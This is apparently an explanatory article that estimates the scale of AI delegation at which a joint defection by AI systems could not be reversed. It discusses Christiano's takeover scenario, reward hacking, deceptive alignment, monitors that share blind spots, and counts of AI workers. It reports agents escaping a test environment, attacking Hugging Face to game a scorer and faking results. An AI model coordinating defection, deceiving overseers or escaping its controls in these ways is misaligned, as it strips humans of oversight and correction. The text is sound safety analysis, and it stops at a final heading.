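# How much would AI systems have to run before their joint defection could not be reversed?

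## What the threshold question asks

AI systems do a growing amount of work that people used to do, and the people responsible for it do not approve every action. If such systems ran enough of a country's economy, infrastructure and armed forces, and many of them turned against their operators at once, the operators might be unable to regain control. The threshold question is how much the systems would have to run for that to happen.

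Suppose AI systems handle most of the dispatch on a national electricity grid, deciding from minute to minute which power stations should produce more and which less. One afternoon, a large group of them starts issuing orders meant to cause blackouts. If engineers can disconnect the systems and direct the stations by telephone, the disruption lasts an afternoon. If few engineers still know how to do dispatch, or if the same systems also run the telephone network, disconnecting them may be impossible or may do more damage than leaving them on. The threshold lies somewhere between these two cases.

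### Terms

Delegation means letting an AI or automated system carry out a function, with or without a person approving each action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines the term more narrowly, to include a transfer of authority and responsibility and normally to exclude jobs simple enough for a subroutine. The wider sense includes trading algorithms and guided weapons, which matter here although nobody holds them responsible for anything. The delegated share is the percentage of a function that automated systems carry out. It means little without a stated unit, such as tasks, decisions, trades or weapons.

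An AI system defects when it deliberately acts against the people it works for, so a malfunction is not defection, however much damage it causes. Correlated defection is when many AI systems defect at about the same time, either from a shared cause or through coordination. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described such a scenario. One reason to expect correlation, given by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, is that copies of the same model are very likely to share any flaws in their goals. The correlated fraction is the share of the delegated systems that would defect together.

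The decisive threshold is the defecting share above which people could no longer restore control. There is no agreed percentage for it. It probably differs between functions, so two terms help describe where work has been delegated. Embedding is how widely and deeply AI systems reach into the functions a society depends on. Coercive capacity is the ability to compel by force, including weapons, troops, police, and the systems that command and supply them.

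### The defecting share

A simple multiplication makes very different cases comparable:

defecting share = delegated share × correlated fraction × part able to act without human confirmation

The formula is a bookkeeping device for this comparison. It does not come from the literature, and nobody has tested it against events.

Suppose the grid's control room makes 1,000 dispatch decisions a day and AI systems make 600 of them, a delegated share of 60%. Half of the 600 run on one model family, a group of models that one developer built from a common base, and the whole family would defect together. Staff confirm most of these 300 decisions, but 40%, or 120, go straight to the power stations. The defecting share is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12% of all dispatch decisions.

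Each percentage has to describe the group left after the previous step. If the 40% were an average over all 600 delegated decisions, 240 of them would go out unconfirmed, but multiplying the percentages would no longer give a reliable result. For an operator who knew only the averages, the defecting share could be anywhere from zero, if all 240 came from the other models, to 24%, if all 240 came from the suspect family.

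The result also applies only to the unit it is measured in. Twelve per cent of decisions could move most of the country's electricity if they concern the largest stations, or hardly any of it if they concern small ones.

Human confirmation is the hardest factor to measure. It guards against wrong actions, but a system that needs approval to start a power station can still stop working without it. If the whole family stopped, the operators would lose all 300 of its decisions, 30% of the total. Confirmation can also be a formality. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a public register of complaints against automated decisions in which the auditors are themselves AI systems and complaints almost never succeed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, sets a stricter test. It defines control as requiring a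 person who can notice that something is seriously wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo the result, and who would face consequences for failing to act. A clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour would fail that test, so the decisions the clerk approves count as unconfirmed.

### Dependence, harm and lost control

Even if the grid's operators knew the figure was exactly 12%, they would not know whether they could recover. Discussions often fail to distinguish three conditions that can occur separately: depending on a system, suffering harm when it fails, and being unable to regain control of it.

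A grid company depends on its AI systems if it cannot do the work without them at an acceptable cost. It may depend on them for decades without harm. If the systems fail and the lights go out, the company is harmed, but it may keep its authority because its engineers can replace the software the next morning. It passes the decisive threshold only when it has no realistic way to reverse the situation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one of these steps does not support the next. They say that people who have delegated a great deal may still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that delegation ends in permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of those would fail.

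Dependence can be hard to reverse even without defection. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human skill collapses once AI passes a critical level of capability, and recovers far more slowly than it declined. In that model, a society that delegates a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. Keeping a fifth of tasks free of AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline when AI capability is 0.9 on the model's scale. A recovery time of centuries is hard to believe, since professions train newcomers in years, and it probably depends heavily on the recovery rate the model assumes. It is more plausible that skill recovers more slowly than it declines. This matters to the threshold because the engineers who would take back control of the grid are the people whose skills fade.

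People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so severe enough disruption counts as a loss of control. The paper adds that control has levels and is held by particular people or organisations. A grid company may lose control of dispatch while the government can still cut electricity to the data centres. The decisive threshold is the loss of control at the highest level, when nobody is left who could put things right.

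Official definitions of loss of control tend not to distinguish costly recovery from impossible recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) counts a scenario as loss of control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable such a scenario, and noted that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the two cases because extremely costly ones call for a response plan, while impossible ones have to be prevented. The threshold at which a joint defection becomes irreversible is the border between these two classes.

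Gruetzemacher also explains why defection differs from breakdown. When automated systems spiral out of control by accident, breaking the links between them stops the process, as a trading halt stops a falling market. An adversary adapts, and may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, deceive the people hunting for it, or start again once they relax their measures. The same 12% is therefore likely to be far more dangerous as a defecting share than as a failure rate.

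### Apollo Research's "state of vulnerability"

The closest concept in the policy literature to the decisive threshold is the "state of vulnerability" described in the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025) from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In this state, an advanced AI system has, or could get by itself, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it.

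The state has four parts. The deployment context is what job the system does and where. For example, a model that transcribes archived documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the means the system has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are the actions its operators authorise, so a system may have access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts but not to publish them. Capabilities are what the system can do under ideal conditions. The first three correspond loosely to the delegated share and the unconfirmed part in the formula above. The formula omits capabilities, which is one of its weaknesses.

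Society can enter the state by two routes. In the first, people grant the access themselves because they misjudge the system, accept the risk because the system is useful, or fear falling behind competitors. *Who Can Say No?* holds that control is generally lost this way, given away "one delegation at a time". In the second, the AI acquires access that nobody meant it to have. The same paper recounts that this has already happened on a small scale, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment in 2026 and reached another organisation's live systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes people passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining it.

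The trigger is a malfunction, which Stix and colleagues divide into two kinds. Misalignment is when the system's goals depart from what people intended, and "pure malfunction" is an error that such goals did not cause. Only misalignment can produce defection in the sense used here.

The playbook gives no number for the threshold. It states that it cannot predict when AI systems will be capable enough to cause loss of control, which capabilities will matter, or at what level. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and what each one consists of, and they have no accepted way to account for moderate capabilities that are dangerous in combination. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold" that depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions delegate and where human capacity has eroded, but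 it also leaves the value as an open research question.

Stix and colleagues argue that once society is in a state of vulnerability, most pathways eventually lead to loss of control. In their branching diagram, either no trigger ever occurs, which they consider very improbable over a system's whole service life, or one does, and loss of control follows at once or later. They write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" because every change in the system or its surroundings repeats the branching.

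The claim is weaker than it sounds, because most of the branches on a diagram need not carry most of the probability, and the playbook does not estimate any probabilities. The word "eventually" also makes the claim depend on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster is a steady 1% a year, it accumulates to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. If safeguards halve the yearly chance every year, starting from the same 1%, the total never reaches 2%. The argument needs a reason why the yearly risk would not fall, and the diagram does not provide one.

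The playbook's treatment of malfunctions also has a gap. A system that runs for years will almost certainly malfunction at some point, but that does not mean it will make an error grave enough to cause loss of control. Most malfunctions are harmless, as in the playbook's own example of an old language model that misread one rare string of characters.

The branch called "suspended" loss of control, in which safeguards hold the danger back, also poses a difficulty. Stix and colleagues place it in the "unsafe world" and define it as a disaster that will happen later. But they also say that society could in theory maintain the suspension over time, and they recommend trying. If the suspension lasted, control would never be lost, contrary to their definition.

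Finally, the outcome the playbook predicts is broader than an irreversible loss of control. Its "loss of control" includes a bounded class, which is hard and expensive but possible to contain, and a strict class, which it equates with events such as human extinction. Four of the twelve concrete scenarios it identifies in the literature end in extinction. The playbook excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain, although the decisive threshold concerns exactly that outcome, in which people survive but cannot regain control. So even if most pathways ended in loss of control as the playbook defines it, many might stop short of the threshold.

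A more modest point still holds. In a state of vulnerability, nobody can prove in advance that no trigger will come, so safety depends on safeguards that have to keep working. Carlsmith makes much the same point with the term "global vulnerability conditions", under which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems do not choose to seize it, or because active efforts to restrict their options succeed. Carlsmith expects the default path of AI development to lead to these conditions, and treats the difficulty of avoiding disempowerment afterwards as a separate question. Carlsmith also distinguishes attempts to seize power that would very likely succeed from those with only a real chance of success. On that view, the decisive threshold is probably a range over which the odds of recovery worsen, and any single percentage would be a simplification.

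### The point of no return

The threshold also has a date, which may fall well before any defection. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, distinguishes the day AI systems hold political power from the earlier day when people lose the ability to do much about it. He calls the earlier day the point of no return and argues that plans should focus on it.

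In one of his three examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. The remaining example bears most directly on delegation. Limited AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow their progress or keep them out of positions of power. No system has defected, and engineers could still switch any of them off, but the political ability to decide to do so is gone.

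Lead times have the same effect even without political obstacles. Suppose the grid company's contracts will push its defecting share past the threshold in 2032, and training enough dispatchers to prevent this takes four years. The company would have to decide to train them by 2028, when everything still appears to be under control.

Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. The date of the point of no return also depends on who is acting and what they are prepared to do. A company that will consider only retraining its staff reaches it sooner than a government willing to cut the power to its own data centres. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response extends to shutting down critical infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Anyone who gives a figure for the decisive threshold therefore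 also has to state what people would give up to regain control.

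## Why many AI systems might defect at the same time

An AI system that defected alone would usually fail, because its operators could call on other AI systems to oppose it. Defection could become irreversible only if many systems defected together, so the share that would do so matters as much as how much is delegated to AI. Paul Christiano described how joint defection could happen in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) and developed the account in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023).

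### Christiano's scenario

In the talk, Christiano imagines a world that has deployed AI very widely before anything goes wrong. AI systems design and run warehouses, factories, data centres and robots. They write the large majority of code, handle complicated litigation, make most trades and run most investment firms. They also run much of the critical infrastructure, do most law enforcement, and would fight a war if one broke out. People who still work in these fields depend on AI to tell them what is going on and advise them on strategy. He gives no percentages for how much is delegated, only terms such as "most".

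In such a world, people also have to rely on AI to monitor AI, because each system works faster than any person and has seen far more data about its field. At present, someone who applies AI to a new field usually has to understand that field well, but Christiano expects AI to take over this work too. Fewer people can then judge a decision by examining it, so most have to judge it by its results. Conflict makes this harder, because decisions have to be quick and each side tries to confuse the other. *What failure looks like* compares the safeguards to immune systems and says that these safeguards work only while they can outthink whatever they are meant to suppress. Once AI outthinks people, the safeguards have to run on AI as well, and the fault that corrupted the first systems may corrupt the safeguards too.

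Christiano does not consider this arrangement bad in itself. People already trust processes they do not understand, such as the workings of an Amazon warehouse. Even in the futures he regards as good, AI systems eventually become able to take over if they act together, but people allow this only once they are confident that the systems would not try. If he is right, limits on delegation only delay the point at which a takeover becomes possible, and safety eventually depends on keeping the correlated fraction close to zero.

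He did not think the world had reached that point in February 2023. If every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned on humanity at once, he said, "I think we'd probably be OK." He added that this was not totally obvious and depended on how cleverly the systems acted. He was speaking without having done a calculation, and AI has taken on a lot of work since then.

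An audience member objected that people already lived in such a world, since a failure of the power grid would kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano accepted that this was plausible but replied that his argument concerned a particular class of AI systems, produced in a certain way, and not the failure of all electronic devices. Someone else raised PID controllers, the simple feedback devices that hold temperatures and flows steady in industrial plants. Christiano agreed that the failure of an ordinary technology could be deadly, and said that even the loss of all cars might be, but he found it striking that AI systems might want to take over.

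The reply is sound as far as it goes, because a broken grid does not resist repair. But the objection also shows that defecting systems could do enormous harm while running only a small part of the economy, if that part included the grid. They would probably need to run a much smaller share to cause a disaster than to prevent humans from ever regaining control.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not reverse such a large delegation. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once people had handed over all their work, they would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. Almost every worker in the world would by then be an AI that opposed the reversal.

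### Reward hacking and deceptive alignment

Christiano gives two reasons why AI systems might try to disempower people. One is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. When developers cannot judge an action by looking at it, they let the system carry it out, measure the result, and adjust the system towards whatever scored well. The system may then score best by corrupting the measurement. It might flatter the people who rate it, write code that breaks the tests, falsify logs, or take over a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems could permanently avoid low scores by collectively disempowering humanity.

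Christiano does not expect systems to move steadily along this range, because developers would notice many of the intermediate steps and penalise them. The penalties could train a system to stop cheating or to cheat only when nobody will find out. He considers it unclear which would happen.

The other reason is deceptive alignment. A system might end up with an arbitrary goal, such as its own survival, and work out that developers will alter it if it behaves badly in training. It would then behave well until it had a chance to take over. *What failure looks like* makes a similar argument about "influence-seeking" systems. Good performance is an effective way to gain influence, so training rewards these systems just as it rewards honest ones. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, but only a narrow range would match what its developers intended.

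Both arguments are speculative. In the talk, Christiano put the probability of such outcomes in the "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely, and said that clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance if the problems were real.

### Why the defections might coincide

AI systems that share a motive to defect would still need a reason to do so at the same time, and Christiano explains the timing by opportunity. While a takeover is impossible, no system would gain by attempting one, so all of them behave well, including those that would prefer to take over. When a takeover becomes possible, it does so for all of them at about the same time. If the most capable systems share the same flaw, they may all stop behaving well at once.

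Each system's best choice also depends on what the others do. If the others remain loyal, they will crush a lone rebel. If the others rebel, nobody is left to punish one more. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup, in which people join when they expect others to join. Both general loyalty and general rebellion can therefore sustain themselves, and he describes several ways of passing from one to the other:

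- A shock such as a war could make it harder for people to notice problems and respond.
- A few systems could misbehave, making a loss of human control look more likely, which would draw in others.
- The systems could tell each other that the time had come.

The easier a takeover would be, the fewer systems it takes to start the process.

According to the essay, an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. The essay also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated institutions under them ignore it. Their attempt to respond fails for the same reason.

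An audience member asked Christiano whether AI might take over a single country first, such as North Korea. He said that would surprise him, but that small local failures were likely and could be a great source of evidence. He worried that developers would train their systems not to repeat those particular failures, and that the systems would learn to misbehave only on a scale too large to correct.

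This reasoning assumes that the systems can predict what other systems will do well enough to risk everything on the prediction. People planning a coup often get this wrong. Unlike them, an AI system could consult a copy of itself, but it would have to guess what a rival company's model would do, much as a human plotter does.

### Shared errors

The fraction of AI systems that might defect together depends partly on how many deployed systems run on the same few models. Market share is a poor guide to this because it measures revenue or users, not what the systems control. For example, a country with ten successful AI developers could still use the same model in every power grid control room.

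Even systems built on different models may not be independent. The best-measured evidence is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

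Two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they had the same developer, by 2 percentage points in the set of 71 models and by 7 points in the larger set. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, reports that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. It concludes that using more providers does not address the main cause. If that holds generally, the correlated fraction could rise at the same time as better models lead people to delegate more.

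These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Random choice sets too low a baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models also err mainly on hard or ambiguous questions, where one tempting answer may attract them all. Some answers are also wrongly counted as errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models were marked wrong on, and found cases in which the models agreed because the test was flawed.

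Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), tested whether models that produce text differently also make different mistakes. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much structure each pair of models shared by testing how much better their responses compressed together than apart. After removing the effects of length and character frequency, they compared the result with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that produced text differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, even after allowing for similarity of meaning and for ability, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Diversity therefore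 helps, but today's models are far from independent even in a mixed group.

Shared errors matter most for the AI systems that monitor other AI systems, because a monitor with the same blind spots as the system it watches could miss a defection without taking part in it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, and a majority vote among five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

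### Shared intent

None of this shows that the models would defect together. Defection has to be deliberate, and the tests in these studies measured factual knowledge, not intent. The models' wrong answers were failed attempts at the right ones, like the matching mistakes two students make in an exam after learning from the same faulty textbook.

A weakness shared by the methods meant to give AI systems acceptable goals would be more direct evidence that many systems might defect at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions under which they might fail, including sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the model, and collusion between AI systems. The paper starts from the premise that stacking safeguards works only if they fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time,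 the chance that all fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

The three training methods that need the fewest resources share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings by an AI that follows written principles, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to jumps in capability, early deception and good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations. They also rely on judging an answer being easier than producing one, and none prevents a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on a task such as writing insecure code. Their weaknesses differ only in that human ratings leave no room for collusion between AI systems.

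Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, fail in different ways. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity directly, so collusion does not affect it, but a model that had learned deception early might evade it. Dung and Mai suggest that each method could cover most of the other's gaps, if developers can combine them.

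The analysis is theoretical and, by its own description, highly exploratory. It treats methods as sharing a weakness if each has a non-negligible chance of failing under the same condition, so they need not all fail together. It covers methods that one developer might combine, not methods used by rivals. The reasoning also applies to rivals that train their models in much the same way, because a condition that defeats the method at one company may defeat it at another. But two failures need not produce the same goal. One company's system might want to protect its score and another's to preserve itself, and neither would gain much from the other's success. Christiano's argument requires the systems to share only the aim of ending human control, and to trust each other long enough to achieve it.

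In the one large case of joint misbehaviour so far, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

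The correlated fraction of 90% applies only to agents that had found the board, though it would be alarming if it held for all agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and 700 is at most a few per cent of them. Many of the agents that went looking for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks, so they were not a random sample. The case suggests that copies of one model can act together very readily once they are in contact, but that the same tendency may produce no joint action without contact.

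The agents' motives also differed from those of rebels. They knew that the attack was outside their task, so it counts as defection, but most wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also had a general inclination to help their peers. This was reward hacking by a large group of agents, similar to the early stages of Christiano's first route. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and warn that it may have described the agents' conduct too charitably.

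### Why the correlated fraction might be small

Rival developers have strong reasons to keep their systems from cooperating and to expose each other's failures. Even customers of the same company run different versions of its systems, update them at different times, and give them different instructions and permissions. A flaw that appears only under certain conditions would affect only the systems that meet them. An operator can add to this variety, for instance by having one company's model check another's.

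A joint defection could also succeed in some countries and not others. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems and their robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI systems and armies remain under human control and both kinds of state survive. People would have permanently lost control of only those two countries. Shulman generally expected such intermediate outcomes to be unstable. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

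The most valuable protection would be AI systems that side with people. Each system that stays loyal reduces the defecting share, and if it also fights the defectors, it raises the share they need to win. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging on this point. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, reports that three of the agents considered warning humans, but investigators found no evidence that any of them tried. Nearly all of those agents were copies of one model, though, so the incident does not show whether a different company's model would have raised the alarm. Misbehaviour is not confined to OpenAI's models. The Decoder, in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments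 or faked results. These incidents were separate, so they suggest a common tendency rather than coordination.

### What halving the correlated fraction does

The defecting-share formula shows how much these protections could be worth. Rearranged, it gives the amount of delegation at which a joint defection would reach the decisive threshold:

delegated share needed = decisive threshold ÷ (correlated fraction × part able to act without human confirmation)

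Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold for some function is 10% of all decisions and that half of the suspect systems' decisions take effect without human confirmation.

| Correlated fraction | Delegated share needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 200%, which is impossible |

Halving the correlated fraction doubles the share of decisions that AI would have to make for the defectors to reach the threshold. If the fraction is below 20%, they could not reach it even if AI made every decision. An operator who divided the work among independent models could delegate far more at the same risk. However, the evidence on shared errors is a reason to doubt that buying from several companies makes models independent.

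The table treats the correlated fraction as fixed, but in Christiano's account it grows with delegation because more systems join when success looks likely. Suppose a fifth of the systems would defect at 30% delegation and four-fifths at 50%. If half of their decisions were unconfirmed at both levels, the defecting share would rise from 3% to 20%. An operator who had measured the correlated fraction at 30% delegation would expect a defecting share of only 5% at 50% delegation.

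## Estimates that count AI workers

One way to judge the danger of a joint defection is to count the AI workers that could take part. In the best-known count, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it almost immediately. He published the estimate in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes.

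Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, focused on AI far more intelligent than people, which might invent new weapons or manipulate anyone it dealt with. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems with ordinary human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. The systems in his example can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. He leaves aside why they would turn on people and assumes they would all coordinate, which sets the correlated fraction at 100%.

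### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training an AI model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. When the training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run copies of the model.

Karnofsky took his quantities from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

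10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year. If training had taken only four months, the same computers could run about 900 million copies at once.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. They would also equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion. He regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. There might soon be billions of them.

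Karnofsky expected critics to reply that rival companies and governments would have their own AI and keep one another in check. He answered with the premise of the whole estimate, that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

The division is correct, but the result depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train human-level AI. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and noted that a later date would make the numbers larger. An earlier date could make them much smaller. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. If a training run of that size had produced human-level AI, and each copy needed as much computation to run as in Karnofsky's estimate, the developer could have run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

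The developer might also have other uses for the computers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the common assumption that a company would run millions of digital researchers on the cluster that trained them. A company that wanted better AI would still need computers for experiments and further training.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch counted one digital worker as enough running AI to do as much work as one human on the tasks AI can do.

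The calculation starts with the amount of text that OpenAI's models handle. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Epoch estimated the daily total for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, in two ways:

- From hardware: OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
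- From usage: ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from businesses that connect their own software to the model, that makes 20 trillion.

Epoch combined these into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It again used two methods to estimate the other input, how many tokens make up one person's working day.

| Basis for one working day | Tokens per worker per day | Digital workers |
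|---|---|---|
| Human thought, at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 uses on a software task that takes a person an hour, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

The figure of 7 million is the median after combining both methods. The range is wide partly because the number of AI tokens needed to replace one human token varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate than a person would use in thinking, but used at least three times as many as a person on the software tasks. The same computers could therefore do the work of many more translators than software developers.

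An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. OpenAI's hardware would have supported only about 100,000 workers using the common guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, or about a million using Karnofsky's 10¹⁴. Estimates of one company's AI workforce on one date can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds between reasonable methods.

Epoch also warns that OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million people, because most jobs include tasks that AI could not do at all. Most of these digital workers also did not act on their own. In the usage method, four-fifths of the tokens belong to ChatGPT conversations, where a harmful answer has no effect unless the reader acts on it, so most of the workers would have added little to the defecting share.

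### Computing capacity and who uses it

Epoch has since published much better data on hardware. It measures a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the fleet's peak speed. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and between 12 and 16 million were probably running.

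Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this the five largest American developers used, whether they owned the chips or rented them. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
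| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between research and serving customers. No developer had more than about a sixth of the world's AI computing power. If every model run by one developer had defected, others would still have controlled most of it.

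AI work could become more concentrated. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's AI computing, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80% of it within five years. Their models would then do most of the world's AI work, and the correlated fraction could rise even if no model became more inclined to defect.

Li and Bye (2026) made the most recent estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to estimate how many chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027, and then estimated how many agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, they would work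 as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

This is a forecast of capacity. Li and Bye note that slow data centre construction could delay the chips' use, and that customers may not want so many agents.

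### From 7 million to 300 million

Karnofsky's 300 million is about 43 times Epoch's median for OpenAI, or 5.4 doublings. How long that growth would take depends on which kind of computing capacity matters. Total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Newer chips are especially good at running agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

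| Growth per year | Time from 400,000 to 300 million | Time from 7 million to 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 3.3-fold | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 4.6-fold | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |

If growth is counted from October 2025, Epoch's median estimate reaches 300 million between spring 2028 and late 2029. But the starting number is more uncertain than the growth rate. The top of Epoch's interval had already reached 300 million in 2025, and the bottom might not reach it until 2032.

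The two counts also use different units. Epoch's digital worker works eight hours a day, while Karnofsky's copies run around the clock. At eight hours per worker, 300 million copies equal 900 million workers, which widens the gap to seven doublings. Karnofsky's copies can also do anything a remote worker can, an ability that more chips would not give GPT-5.

The number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability could grow faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, the same budget would buy 43 times as many workers of GPT-5's ability in about a year and a half. But companies have put much of the gain into more capable models that use more computing for each task.

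### Models that reason at length

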